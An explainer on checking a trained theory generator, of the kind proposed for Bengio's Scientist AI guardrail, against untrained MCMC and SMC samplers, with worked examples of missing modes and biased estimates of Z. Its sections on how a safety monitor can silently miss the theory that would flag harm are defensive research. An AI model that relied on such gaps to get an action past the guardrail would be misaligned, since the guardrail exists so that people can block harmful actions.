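# Checking a trained theory generator against untrained Monte Carlo samplers

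## Theory generators and the theories they leave out

A theory generator is a neural network trained to take in a body of data and propose theories that explain it. For example, it might take in measurements of gene activity and propose diagrams of which gene regulates which, or take in a large collection of text and propose short programs or statements in plain English. Ideally, the network proposes each theory in proportion to its probability given the data, so a theory with a probability of 30% makes up about 30% of the proposals. Some designs for safer AI depend on such a network, because a system that weighs every plausible explanation of its data can refuse an action if any of them predicts harm.

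A weakness of these designs is that the network's output doesn't show when it has left out a plausible theory. Engineers can check for omissions by taking a sample of cases, running a slow, untrained sampling algorithm on each, and looking for probable theories that the algorithm finds but the network didn't propose. Two suitable families of algorithm are Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which statisticians have used for decades to sample from probability distributions too large to write out in full.

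### The posterior over theories

Bayes' rule gives a precise meaning to "as often as the evidence warrants". Each theory T starts with a prior probability P(T), which it has before any data come in. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an essay of 2024, suggests a prior that favours brevity: write the theory in some fixed language, count its length L in bits, and make the prior proportional to 2^−L. A theory that takes 13 bits to state then starts with one eighth of the prior of a theory that takes 10. The data D enter through the likelihood P(D | T), the probability that the theory assigns to what people actually observed. Multiplying the two gives the theory's score:

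score(T) = P(T) × P(D | T)

Three extra bits of length therefore pay for themselves only if they make the data at least eight times as likely. To turn scores into probabilities, one divides each by the sum of them all, the normalising constant Z:

P(T | D) = score(T) / Z

The resulting distribution is the posterior over theories, and it is what a theory generator should reproduce.

A score concerns a single theory, and for many kinds of theory a computer can calculate it quickly. Some scores have to be approximated, for example when a theory describes only part of the world and its likelihood is hard to compute. Z is far harder to calculate because it depends on every theory that the language can express. There are 2^300 strings of 300 bits, about 2 × 10^90, which exceeds the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even much smaller families are too large to enumerate.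 Causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects without forming a loop, number about 4 × 10^18 for just ten variables, and a machine that scored a million of them per second would need some 130,000 years. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) points out that the high-scoring objects in such spaces can also lie very far apart, so finding one gives little help in finding the next.

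The ratio of two theories' posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their scores, because Z cancels. The two scores can therefore be used to tell which theory is more probable and by what factor, but not whether the two together make up 90% of the posterior or a thousandth of it. That share also depends on all the theories nobody has looked at.

### Amortized inference and GFlowNets

A conventional sampler starts from scratch on every new dataset. Amortized inference does most of the work in advance. Engineers train a network once, using a lot of computation, and it can then solve each new inference problem quickly. Bengio sees generalisation as the main attraction. A network can use regularities among theories to assign sensible probabilities to many it never encountered in training. It can also keep improving without new observations, because it learns from scores, which a computer can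 produce in any quantity.

*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, contrasts MCMC with trained networks, which are faster but lack one of its guarantees. An MCMC run that converges returns the posterior of the assumed model by construction, even if that model describes reality poorly. When real data differ from the simulated data used to train a network, the network's output can drift away from the posterior and reflect the training distribution and the network's own biases.

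A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is designed to sample objects in proportion to a score. It builds each object in small steps. For a causal graph, it might start with no arrows and add one at a time until it stops. At each step the network assigns probabilities to the possible next moves. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) gives the training goal as making the probability of finishing at an object x proportional to a reward R(x), which for a theory generator is the score. In a common version of the training, the network jointly learns the forward probabilities of each step, backward probabilities that retrace how a finished object was built, and an estimate of Z. For a given route to x, the loss measures the mismatch between Z times the forward probabilities and R(x) times the backward ones. If the mismatch is zero on every possible route, the network samples exactly in proportion to the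 reward, but training measures the mismatch only on the routes it tries.

### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose the best-known system that contains a theory generator. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and pursue no goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail, which would estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. Scientist AI's world model generates causal theories, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability. Its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories, so a question gets an intermediate probability when plausible theories disagree on it. Bengio and colleagues name GFlowNet training as one way to build the world model, but concede that such methods have so far produced only theories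 from narrow domains, with descriptions short enough for a network much smaller than today's leading models.

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, has since reworked the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements in natural language, and an Explainer, a "learned amortized proposal model". Given a question, the Explainer suggests statements that bear on the answer but that the data do not settle directly. The Predictor supplies the probability of each statement and averages over them. The Explainer corresponds only roughly to the 2025 world model, because it selects which statements to consider and leaves the weighing to the Predictor. Its omissions still matter, because the average leaves out any statement it does not suggest.

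The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, but comparing its answers with and without the Explainer is not a reliable way to catch omissions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) identifies agreement between the two answers with the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), where z runs over the possible values of whatever the Explainer has suggested. That law holds for any z, relevant or irrelevant, so a perfectly coherent Predictor's two answers would agree even if the Explainer had left out the most important consideration.

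No finished system of this kind exists yet. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check*.

### Missing modes

In the 2024 essay, Bengio divides the errors of such a network into three categories. The network may have missing modes, meaning it leaves out highly probable theories. (A mode is a group of probable theories separated from the rest by improbable ones.) It may have spurious modes, which are theories it treats as plausible although the data count against them. Or it may assign somewhat inaccurate probabilities to the right theories.

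Bengio's ranking of these errors follows from a rule for acting safely, which is to reject any action that some plausible theory predicts will cause major harm. The correct theory should be among the plausible ones, so if an action is dangerous, at least one theory will flag it. A spurious mode can only add false alarms, and it is easy to find because anyone can draw theories from the network and test them against the data. Further training can correct inaccurate probabilities, and the size of the training error indicates how wide a safety margin to leave in the meantime. A missing mode is worse because it can remove the theory that would have flagged the danger, and the system then confidently reports a low probability of harm. Bengio's scheme uses the same posterior to suggest actions and to vet them, so a theory missing from one step is also missing from the other.

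Drawing more samples from the network does not help because, as Bengio points out, the network gives a missing mode very little probability and so does not sample it. *Mixture of GFlowNets* quantifies this. A standard network gives every object some probability above zero, so "never proposes" means "not within any realistic number of draws". The expected number of draws needed to reach a region grows as one over its probability under the network. A theory that the network generates with probability one in a billion takes about a billion draws to appear, and the first million give no evidence that it is worth waiting for.

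A generator's output can look clean even when it leaves out a theory. In a small invented example, there are only six theories, A to F, and their scores add up to Z = 100. Real scores are tiny fractions, but multiplying them all by the same constant doesn't change the posterior. The generator never proposes B but is otherwise exact.

| Theory | Score | True posterior probability | Generator's probability |
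|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.40 | 0.533 |
| B | 25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 15 | 0.15 | 0.200 |
| D | 10 | 0.10 | 0.133 |
| E | 6 | 0.06 | 0.080 |
| F | 4 | 0.04 | 0.053 |

The generator spreads B's quarter of the posterior over the other five theories in proportion to their scores. An engineer who sees only the generator's proposals can divide each theory's score by its frequency among them, and will get 75 for all five. The engineer would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that the generator works perfectly and that Z is 75. Suppose B predicts with certainty that some action will do serious harm, while the other five predict none. The true probability of harm is 0.25, but the probability estimated from the generator's proposals is zero.

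Trained samplers do leave out modes. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes how training can settle early on the modes that are easy to reach. The sampler then rarely takes routes to the other modes, so those routes contribute little to the updates and become rarer still. *Mixture of GFlowNets* notes that the training loss can appear to have converged while this happens.

An obvious way to recover theories that one network leaves out is to train several and pool their proposals. *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (2026) reports a test of this on a 31-by-31 grid whose reward lies in rings, with about 80% of the target probability in a distant ring. The experimenters trained three GFlowNets independently and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. In every run, all three networks concentrated on the same easy inner ring and put almost no probability on the distant one. The total variation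 distance between their pooled output and the target was 0.80 each time, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Three networks that learned to divide the grid among themselves reduced the distance to 0.08, so this kind of network can reach the distant ring. A grid is very different from a space of scientific theories, and more training might have changed the result. Still, agreement among independently trained networks is weak evidence that they have missed nothing.

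Bengio himself proposes two remedies. The first is to train the network on theories from a more exploratory sampler as well as on its own. The second is to give it every theory people have already written down, so that it can miss only what humans have missed too. Both should reduce the problem, but neither shows how much of it remains. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Without visiting every spot, a searcher can never be sure of having found them all.

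### The rejected method as an auditor

MCMC needs only the score, and Bengio grants that in principle it could do the whole job without a network. But Bengio and colleagues (2025) reject it as potentially very slow and inaccurate, chiefly because it mixes poorly, meaning that the sampler has trouble moving among all the regions that hold probability. They are discussing the inference machine, but the objection applies at least as strongly to a search through theories. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) explain in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that MCMC makes small random changes to its last sample, so the time it needs to get from one mode to another can grow exponentially when the modes are tiny and far apart.

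That is a good reason to choose a different method as the main engine of a system that has to answer questions all day. An auditor has an easier task. It can run offline on a few selected datasets for hours or days, and it doesn't have to reproduce the whole posterior to be useful. If it finds theory B even once, the engineer can compute B's score, see without knowing Z that it is more than half of A's, and ask why the generator proposes A in half its draws but never proposes B.

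The method used to check a trained generator should itself be untrained, because a second trained network may have learned to miss the same theories, as the three GFlowNets on the grid did. A fixed algorithm that uses only the score cannot learn to miss theories, although it can still miss some for other reasons.

No published work appears to propose exactly this audit for a theory generator, though the audit combines established techniques. The most closely related work tests other things. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) estimates how much probability a trained sampler has missed and compares the estimate with one from SMC, on artificial targets with a known answer. *BayesFlow 2* implements a workflow that flags datasets unlike those in training and, where a likelihood is available, can correct the network's posterior for them. In LawZero's 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues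 suggest using Langevin dynamics, a relative of MCMC, to search the space of possible Predictors for dangerous ones. That search would not look for theories that a given Explainer leaves out.

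## How Markov chain Monte Carlo samples theories

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. MCMC uses such a chain to walk through the space of theories, usually one small edit at a time. The statistician designs the walk so that, in the long run, it spends 25% of its steps at a theory with posterior probability 0.25. The list of theories it visited then serves as a sample from the posterior.

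### The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm

The standard algorithm for such a walk comes from a 1953 physics paper by Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues, and the statistician W. K. Hastings generalised it in 1970. The algorithm uses the score and a proposal Q(T′ | T), which is the probability of suggesting theory T′ when the chain is at theory T.

1. Start at any theory T with a score above zero.
2. Draw a candidate T′ from Q(T′ | T), for example by making a random edit to T.
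3. Compute the acceptance probability: α = min(1, [score(T′) / score(T)] × [Q(T | T′) / Q(T′ | T)]).
4. Move to T′ with probability α. Otherwise stay at T and record T again.
5. Return to step 2.

The first ratio in step 3 favours theories with higher scores. The second corrects for edits that the proposal is more likely to make in one direction than in the other. Z cancels in the first ratio, so the algorithm never has to compute it.

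In the example with six theories, suppose the proposal picks one of the other five at random, each with probability 1/5. This proposal is symmetric, so the second ratio is always 1. From A, with a score of 40, the chain accepts a proposed move to F, with a score of 4, with probability 0.1. It always accepts the reverse move. Across all five possible moves, the chain leaves A on only 30% of the steps that start there, and the repeated entries for A bring its share up to 40%.

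The chain also reaches B, the theory the generator never proposes. From A it moves to B with probability 1/5 × 25/40 = 0.125, and from C, D, E or F with probability 0.2. It therefore reaches B in at most eight steps on average, wherever it starts.

### Why the walk settles on the posterior

Write p(T) for the posterior probability of T, and suppose that the chain's current theory already follows this distribution. The probability that the chain is at T and moves to T′ on the next step is

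p(T) × Q(T′ | T) × α = min( p(T) Q(T′ | T), p(T′) Q(T | T′) )

Swapping T and T′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the flow of probability from T to T′ equals the flow back, a property called detailed balance. Between A and F, for example, the flow is 0.40 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008 in one direction and 0.04 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.008 in the other. Every theory gains as much probability as it loses, so a chain that has reached the posterior stays there.

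For the chain to converge to the target distribution from any starting point, it must meet two more conditions. It must be irreducible, meaning that it can get from any theory with a positive score to any other in a finite number of steps. It must also be aperiodic, meaning that the numbers of steps in which it can return to a theory are not all multiples of some number greater than one. A small chance of staying at the current theory is enough to make an irreducible chain aperiodic. Irreducibility depends on which edits the chain can propose. If they could lengthen theories but never shorten them, the chain would not be irreducible.

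When both conditions hold, the probability that the chain is at a given theory converges to that theory's posterior probability. A chain that starts at F has probability 0.2 of being at A after one step, 0.3 after two and 0.35 after three. The difference from A's posterior probability of 0.40 halves at every step.

MCMC is asymptotically exact in the sense that its guarantee holds in the limit of infinitely many steps. The guarantee does not limit how many steps a chain needs to approximate the posterior well. In a large space, a chain can satisfy every condition above and still miss most of the posterior in any run of practical length, especially if it has to pass through improbable theories to get from one probable theory to another.

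### Burn-in and effective draws

The early part of a run reflects its starting point, so practitioners discard it as burn-in. They usually decide how much to discard by checking when the scores level off, but this can mislead them if the chain has only settled in one region. A good starting point shortens burn-in. *Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding* (2021) describes a system that samples logical theories to explain a growing set of sentences. When a new sentence arrives, the chain resumes from the last theory it sampled, which greatly reduces the number of steps it needs. An auditor could similarly start from the generator's proposals, but a short run might then stay close to theories the generator already produces.

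Successive draws also resemble each other. The autocorrelation ρ(k) measures how strongly a quantity at one step correlates with the same quantity k steps later. For a run of n steps, the effective number of draws is

n_eff = n / (1 + 2 × [ρ(1) + ρ(2) + ρ(3) + …])

A chain's effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate a quantity equally well. It equals the number of steps divided by one plus twice the sum of the autocorrelations. In the six-theory example, the autocorrelation of whether the chain is at A is 0.5 after one step, 0.25 after two, and so on. These values add up to 1, so 3,000 steps are equivalent to 1,000 independent draws and estimate A's probability with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Chains that make small edits in large spaces can stay correlated for thousands of steps, which makes their effective sample size much smaller.

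Some practitioners thin a run by keeping, for example, only every hundredth theory. Thinning saves work when each recorded theory takes a lot of computation to process, but it adds no information. A high effective number of samples doesn't prove that a run went well, because engineers estimate the autocorrelations from the run itself. The effective number can be high even if the chain never left one region.

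An engineer auditing the generator needs enough effective draws to estimate how much probability the generator has missed, but the chain needs to visit a particular theory only once to show that the generator has missed it.

### Editing programs and logical theories

Most of the work in designing a sampler for real theory spaces goes into the edits. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) describes a method that later work on programs and logical theories has reused. Its theories are logical rules for sorting objects into categories, such as "large and red, or round". A probabilistic grammar generates each rule by expanding symbols, and the record of these expansions forms a tree. To propose an edit, the sampler picks one of the tree's expandable nodes at random, deletes everything below it and uses the grammar to generate a new subtree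 there. An edit near the tips changes only a detail, but an edit at the root replaces the whole rule, so the chain can reach any rule from any other and is therefore irreducible.

This proposal isn't symmetric. Let n(T) be the number of nodes where the sampler could cut T, and g(T) the probability that the proposal grammar generates T's tree. The acceptance probability is then

α = min(1, [score(T′) / score(T)] × [n(T) / n(T′)] × [g(T) / g(T′)])

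The sampler picks a given node with probability 1/n(T) when moving from T to T′ and 1/n(T′) when moving back, which accounts for the second ratio. The third ratio compares the grammar's probabilities of generating the old subtree and the new one. The rest of the tree is the same before and after the move, so its probability cancels.

If the proposal grammar also supplies the prior, g cancels the prior in the score, leaving only the likelihood ratio and the node counts. For example, if an edit expands a rule from four nodes to eight and makes the data 1.5 times as likely, the chain accepts it with probability 1.5 × 4/8 = 0.75. Simpler theories still have an advantage because the grammar rarely generates complicated subtrees.

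Leaving out the correction changes the distribution the chain converges to. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), for instance, has a language model propose edits to theories written in plain English and accepts them on the likelihood ratio alone. The usual proof of convergence to the posterior therefore doesn't apply to its chains.

In *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought*, Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012) modeled how children learn by applying subtree edits to whole theories. Each theory is a set of logical laws, such as "X and Y interact if X is a magnet and Y is magnetic". The concepts start as blank labels, and the sampler must determine which objects each one applies to. Two labels and ten objects allow about a million possible assignments, and an exact likelihood would sum over all of them. Ullman and colleagues used only the best assignment that a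 second, inner sampler could find, so their scores are approximations.

They tested the method in two small domains. In the first, the data were statements such as "an eagle is a bird" and "an eagle has claws". The sampler started with two simple laws and had to find two more, that members of a category also belong to the broader categories above it and that they inherit the category's properties. Of 60 runs of 1,300 steps each, 52 found both laws and eight found only one. In the second domain, the data showed which of ten metal objects interacted, and the sampler had to come up with the distinction between magnets and magnetic objects that are not magnets. Of 70 runs of 1,600 steps each, 50 found the correct theory or a logical equivalent, and the rest ended with a partial theory. Runs typically stayed at one theory for a long time and then jumped to a much better one.

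These results support using a chain to find theories more than to measure their probabilities. Ullman and colleagues annealed the chain by raising the acceptance ratio to a power that grew during the run, so the chain became less and less likely to accept a worse theory. Annealing helps the chain settle on a good theory, but the time spent at each theory is no longer proportional to its posterior probability.

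If each run on magnetism misses the right theory with probability 20/70, three independent runs all miss it only about 2% of the time. Ullman and colleagues could calculate the failure rate because they knew the right theory, which an auditor does not know.

Ullman and colleagues also added templates for common forms of law to the sampler's grammar, and found them crucial for learning in a reasonable time. *Making sense of sensory input* (2019) explains that MCMC needs extra guidance because it searches only locally in an enormous space of rule sets. An untrained sampler therefore still depends on its designer's idea of what a plausible theory looks like.

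Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, applied the approach to general programs. The data were strings of symbols that followed a hidden pattern, such as some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and each theory was a program that generates strings. The programs could call themselves, so they could produce very complex patterns. Yang and Piantadosi used the subtree proposals of Goodman and colleagues with parallel tempering, which runs linked chains that differ in how readily they accept worse theories. They also chose a likelihood that gives partial credit to a program that gets only the beginning of a string right. Without partial credit, an almost correct program would score no better than a useless one, so the chain could not improve a program gradually through small edits.

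Yang and Piantadosi tested the sampler on 56 simple patterns, and it learned most of them, often from fewer than ten example strings. It also closely approximated a small English-like grammar after a few hundred examples. It had trouble with strings that contain equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, a pattern that is easy to describe in English but awkward to express with the functions provided. For a grammar of English auxiliary verbs, the sampler found only an approximation, which Yang and Piantadosi suspect was partly because their search was limited.

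They kept the 500 best programs from each chain and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, reasoning that these programs account for nearly all of the posterior probability. They can't confirm this from the run itself, because a program that no chain found would be missing from the total, just as B was missing when the engineer concluded that Z was 75.

Many different programs can make the same predictions. *Bayesian validation of grammar productions for the language of thought* reports that more than 159 million programs produce only 292 different sequences. An auditor who compares programs symbol by symbol could therefore list thousands of theories as missing when they are only rewordings of theories the generator proposed.

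### Editing causal graphs

Deleu (2024) notes in *Generative Flow Networks* that several causal graphs can explain the same data equally well but imply very different causal conclusions, so choosing one arbitrarily could lead to unsafe decisions. If the data show only that X and Y are correlated, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" may have the same score. A generator that proposes only one of them would then miss an equally good explanation.

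The simplest sampler for graphs, which David Madigan and Jeremy York introduced in 1995, adds or deletes one arrow at a time and never proposes a graph with a loop. Kuipers and Moffa (2015) call it structure MCMC in *Partition MCMC for Inference on Acyclic Digraphs*. It picks at random from the current graph's neighbours, which are the graphs one edit away plus the graph itself. The correction, called the proposal ratio, is therefore the current graph's neighbour count divided by the proposed graph's. With three variables, the empty graph has seven neighbours, which are itself and the six graphs with one arrow. A graph with one arrow has six, because the sampler can delete that arrow, add any of four others or leave the graph alone. The proposal ratio for adding the first arrow is therefore 7/6. Without this correction, the chain would visit the empty graph too often.

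The choice of edits can decide whether the chain works. Without a move that reverses an arrow, the chain has to delete the arrow and then add it back in the other direction, passing through a graph that may fit the data badly. Kuipers and Moffa simulated data from a graph with only five variables and ran chains of 50,000 steps. The chains that could reverse arrows stayed near the best-scoring graph, while the others never came close to it.

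Reversals weren't enough for a larger problem. On the Boston Housing data, a standard benchmark with 14 variables and 506 observations, Kuipers and Moffa ran structure MCMC for a million steps from different random seeds. The runs ended on different plateaus, some far below the best score.

Order MCMC, which Nir Friedman and Daphne Koller published in 2003, walks over orderings of the variables instead of graphs. A graph is compatible with an ordering if every arrow points from an earlier variable to a later one. Ten variables have about 3.6 million orderings, compared with 4 × 10^18 graphs. The method works because the usual scores are products with one factor per variable, and each factor depends only on that variable's parents (the variables with arrows into it). Once the ordering is fixed, each variable's parents can be chosen separately, so the total score of all compatible graphs is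 a product of sums:

R(ordering) = ∏ over variables i of [ ∑ over allowed parent sets of S(i, parents) ]

For ten variables, this formula adds up the scores of 2^45 graphs (about 35 trillion) at once. After choosing an ordering, the sampler draws a graph from it by picking each variable's set of parents with probability proportional to the set's score. Users normally limit the number of parents to keep the sums manageable, but a limit that is too low rules out some probable graphs.

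Order MCMC is biased because it counts each graph once for every ordering the graph is compatible with. With three variables, the empty graph is compatible with all six orderings and the chain X → Y → Z with only one, so the sampler gives the empty graph six times too much weight relative to the chain.

Kuipers and Moffa designed partition MCMC to remove this bias. It sorts the variables into layers. The first layer holds the variables with no incoming arrows, the second holds those with none once the first layer is removed, and so on. Each graph has only one such arrangement, so no graph counts twice. The sampler merges neighbouring layers or splits one, then computes the total score of all the graphs that fit the new layers. The chain is irreducible because the sampler can merge all the layers into one and then split it in any way.

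On the Boston Housing data, most partition MCMC runs of 60,000 steps came close to the best score. Every order MCMC run that Kuipers and Moffa show reached that score, but these runs seemed to spend too long on somewhat worse graphs, possibly because of order MCMC's bias. An auditor can tolerate the bias while looking for missing graphs but needs to remove it before estimating their total probability. Kuipers and Moffa suggest using order MCMC to find a good starting point and then switching to partition MCMC.

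They also compared samplers over 100 random seeds. On the housing data, structure MCMC with a reversal move that also redraws both variables' parents found the best graph most often. But its runs kept ending at the same few scores, while the partition runs ended at a wide range of scores. On simulated data from a denser graph, a combination of the two methods did best.

Repeated runs can also give a rough idea of whether a better graph remains undiscovered. Suppose 5 of 20 runs reach the same best graph, so each run has about a 0.25 chance of finding it. Kuipers and Moffa argue that any better graph should be at least as easy to find, which would put the chance of all 20 runs missing it below 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. This holds only if the runs have converged. A better graph surrounded by very poor ones could be much harder to reach than the best graph found so far.

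### The cost in score evaluations

The chain remembers the score of its current theory, so each step needs one new score. What that costs varies widely.

| Study | Theories | Steps per run | Work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman and colleagues | Sorting rules | 30,000 | Check one rule against the examples |
| Ullman and colleagues | Sets of laws | 1,300 to 1,600 | Run an inner sampler to approximate one score |
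| Kuipers and Moffa, structure MCMC | Causal graphs | 1,000,000, without converging | Rescore one or two variables |
| Kuipers and Moffa, partition MCMC | Causal graphs | 60,000 | Rescore about four variables over all their allowed parent sets |

Long runs are practical when scores take little compute. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes an analysis with Fleet, the software library that Yang and Piantadosi built for their study. Fleet made about a million proposals a minute over short logical expressions, and about five billion in total. The English-like grammar was harder, and Yang and Piantadosi ran 90 parallel threads on it for seven days.

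Each score would probably take longer to compute in an audit of a more ambitious theory generator. If a score takes a second, a million steps take almost 12 days, and a single chain can't be split among machines because each step depends on the one before. Engineers can run many chains in parallel, but each chain needs its own burn-in.

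## How sequential Monte Carlo samples theories and estimates their total score

Z is hard to estimate from an MCMC run, and the run's steps must be done one after another. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) eases both problems. It moves a population of theories, called particles, from the prior to the posterior in stages. Statisticians adapted it in the early 2000s from signal processing, where engineers used similar methods to track hidden quantities that change over time. Del Moral and Doucet named the general version in *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*.

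### From the prior to the posterior in stages

Each stage raises the likelihood to a power λ between 0 and 1:

p_λ(T) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T)^λ

At λ = 0 the data have no influence, and the distribution is the prior. At λ = 1 it is the posterior. At λ = 0.5, a theory that makes the data 100 times as likely as a rival does has only a tenfold advantage, so theories that fit moderately well still have a chance. The basic algorithm, which Dai, Heng and colleagues (2020) explain in *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers*, goes as follows:

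1. Choose a number of particles N and a rising series of powers, from λ₀ = 0 to 1.
2. Draw N theories independently from the prior.
3. Raise the power from λ_{t−1} to λ_t and give each theory the incremental weight w_t(T) = P(D | T)^(λ_t − λ_{t−1}).
4. Resample by drawing N theories from the current population, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Theories with high weights multiply, and many with low weights disappear.
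5. Move each theory by a few MCMC steps that have the distribution at power λ_t as their target. This turns identical copies into different theories.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the power reaches 1.

The final population is an approximate sample from the posterior. The estimate of Z is the product of the average weights at each stage:

Ẑ = ∏ over stages t of [ (1/N) × ∑ over particles n of w_t(T_n) ]

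Each average estimates the factor by which the total of P(T) × P(D | T)^λ changes when λ rises from λ_{t−1} to λ_t. The total starts at 1, because the prior probabilities add up to 1, and ends at Z. The product of the averages therefore estimates Z.

A run with 1,000 particles, 100 stages and five MCMC steps per stage requires about 500,000 scores. At one second per score, a single machine would take almost six days. The particles interact only when the algorithm resamples, so 1,000 machines could do the same work in under ten minutes, plus communication time.

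Many users let the algorithm choose the powers. At each stage it picks the next power so that the effective sample size of the weights, (∑w)² / ∑w², falls to a set fraction of N, such as one half. The effective sample size is N if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single particle has all the weight.

Researchers already use SMC to search spaces of theories. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* (2025) applies it to formulas that might explain a table of measurements, and argues that MCMC can struggle when the posterior has several modes. But *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that SMC, like MCMC, relies on handcrafted proposals and can require a lot of computation to scale. SMC can also help compute the scores. If a formula contains unknown constants, its likelihood is an average over their possible values, and *Are you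 sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in this kind of modelling, describes SMC methods for estimating such averages.

### A worked case

In the example with six theories, suppose B has only 0.1% of the prior but fits the data extremely well. Its likelihood is 25,000, in the same arbitrary units as the scores, so its score is still 25. The other five theories share the remaining 99.9% of the prior in proportion to their scores. Each has a likelihood of about 75, so their scores still add up to 75.

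An engineer runs SMC with 1,000 particles and the powers 0, 0.5 and 1. The incremental weight at both stages is the square root of the likelihood, which is about 158 for B and 8.66 for the others. If the population matches its expected composition throughout, the run proceeds like this:

| Power | Average weight | Estimate so far | Particles at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8.81 | 8.81 | 18 |
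| 1 | 11.35 | 100 | 250 |

A quarter of the final particles are at B, which is the correct share, but they all descend from one initial draw that happened to be B. The probability that none of the 1,000 initial theories is B is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens and the MCMC moves don't reach B later, every particle has a weight of 8.66 at both stages, and the estimate of Z is 8.66 × 8.66, or about 75.

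The faulty generator's proposals also gave an estimate of 75, so an engineer comparing the two estimates would conclude that nothing is missing. The run shows no sign of a problem either. Its weights are all equal, so the effective sample size is the maximum, 1,000, and an algorithm that chose its own powers would have gone directly from 0 to 1.

Intermediate stages help only if the moves work well. Let v_t be the variance of the weights at stage t divided by the square of their mean. Dai and colleagues show that if the moves produced a fresh, exact draw from the distribution at each power, the relative variance of the estimate would be

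Var(Ẑ / Z) = ∏ over stages t of (1 + v_t / N) − 1

For the six theories and 1,000 particles, going from the prior to the posterior in one stage gives a standard error of about 25% of Z. Adding the stage at power 0.5 cuts it to about 6%, because particles can then move to B at that power, where B has 1.8% of the probability, up from 0.1% under the prior. If no move leads to B, the extra stage makes no difference.

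### Why the estimate of Z is unbiased but its logarithm is too low

SMC's estimate of Z is unbiased, which means that its average over many independent runs equals Z. This follows from the expected value of the fraction of particles at a theory T times the estimate so far. This expected value starts at P(T), because the particles come from the prior, and each stage multiplies it by w_t(T). Resampling doesn't change it, since a theory's expected number of copies is proportional to its weight. The MCMC moves don't change it either, because they preserve the distribution at the current power. At power 1 it equals the theory's score, and adding up the scores of all theories gives Z.

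This argument holds for any number of particles, even when the moves mix badly. It can fail if the algorithm uses the particles to choose its powers or tune its moves. Dai and colleagues suggest tuning in one run and then keeping those settings fixed in a second, which roughly doubles the computation.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong most of the time. This is easiest to see in annealed importance sampling (AIS), an older method that amounts to SMC without resampling. Neal's *Annealed Importance Sampling* (1998) moves each particle independently from the prior to the posterior and multiplies its incremental weights to get its final weight. The estimate of Z is the average of the final weights.

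Suppose an engineer runs AIS on the six theories with only 100 particles, and the moves never lead into or out of B. About 90% of runs then have no particle at B and give an estimate of 75. About 9% have one particle there and give 324, and a few have more and give higher estimates. The average over all runs is exactly 100, although no single run gives an estimate close to 100.

People usually work with log Z, since Z can vary over many orders of magnitude. The logarithm shrinks large overestimates more than it shrinks the shortfalls that balance them, so the average of log Ẑ is less than log Z. This is a case of Jensen's inequality:

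E[log Ẑ] ≤ log E[Ẑ] = log Z

In the example with 100 particles, the average logarithm corresponds to a Z of about 87. Large overestimates are also rare. By Markov's inequality, the probability that Ẑ exceeds Z by a factor of more than a is below 1/a, so a run has less than a 1 in 20 chance of being more than 20 times too high. No similar rule limits underestimates, which are the dangerous errors in an audit because a reference value that is too low makes the generator look complete.

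Averaging several independent runs helps if the engineer averages their estimates of Z before taking the logarithm. But in the example, the engineer would need about 30 runs of 100 particles for a 95% chance that at least one particle starts at B.

Poor settings can cause much larger errors. Xu first tried a weak version of AIS, with a fixed step size and one move per stage. Its estimate of log Z was off by 4.1, so its estimate of Z was off by a factor of about 60. Xu then replaced it with an SMC sampler that resampled, made several moves per stage and adjusted its step size. This new reference was far more competitive.

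### How particles lose a mode

SMC starts from the prior, so the generator has no influence on where the particles begin. Starting from the generator's proposals would save time but lose this independence. The generator gives B zero probability, so with the usual way of blending two distributions, every intermediate distribution would too. The estimate of Z would then settle at 75 however many particles the engineer used. A run from the prior can still miss B, but only through chance or poor moves.

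In a realistic space of theories, the chance of drawing a finished good theory from the prior is negligible, so the run depends on drawing rough versions and improving them while the power is low. A rough version of B may fit the data worse than a rough version of A, even if the finished theories fit almost equally well. Resampling can then eliminate the rough versions of B before the moves improve them.

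For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 particles are rough versions of B, and each has a fifth of the average weight. Resampling leaves two of them on average, and there is about a 14% chance that it leaves none. If the survivors again have a fifth of the average weight at the next stage, the chance of losing them all by the end of that stage is about 70%. With 10,000 particles, 100 of them rough versions of B, the chance of losing them all by then would be about 3%.

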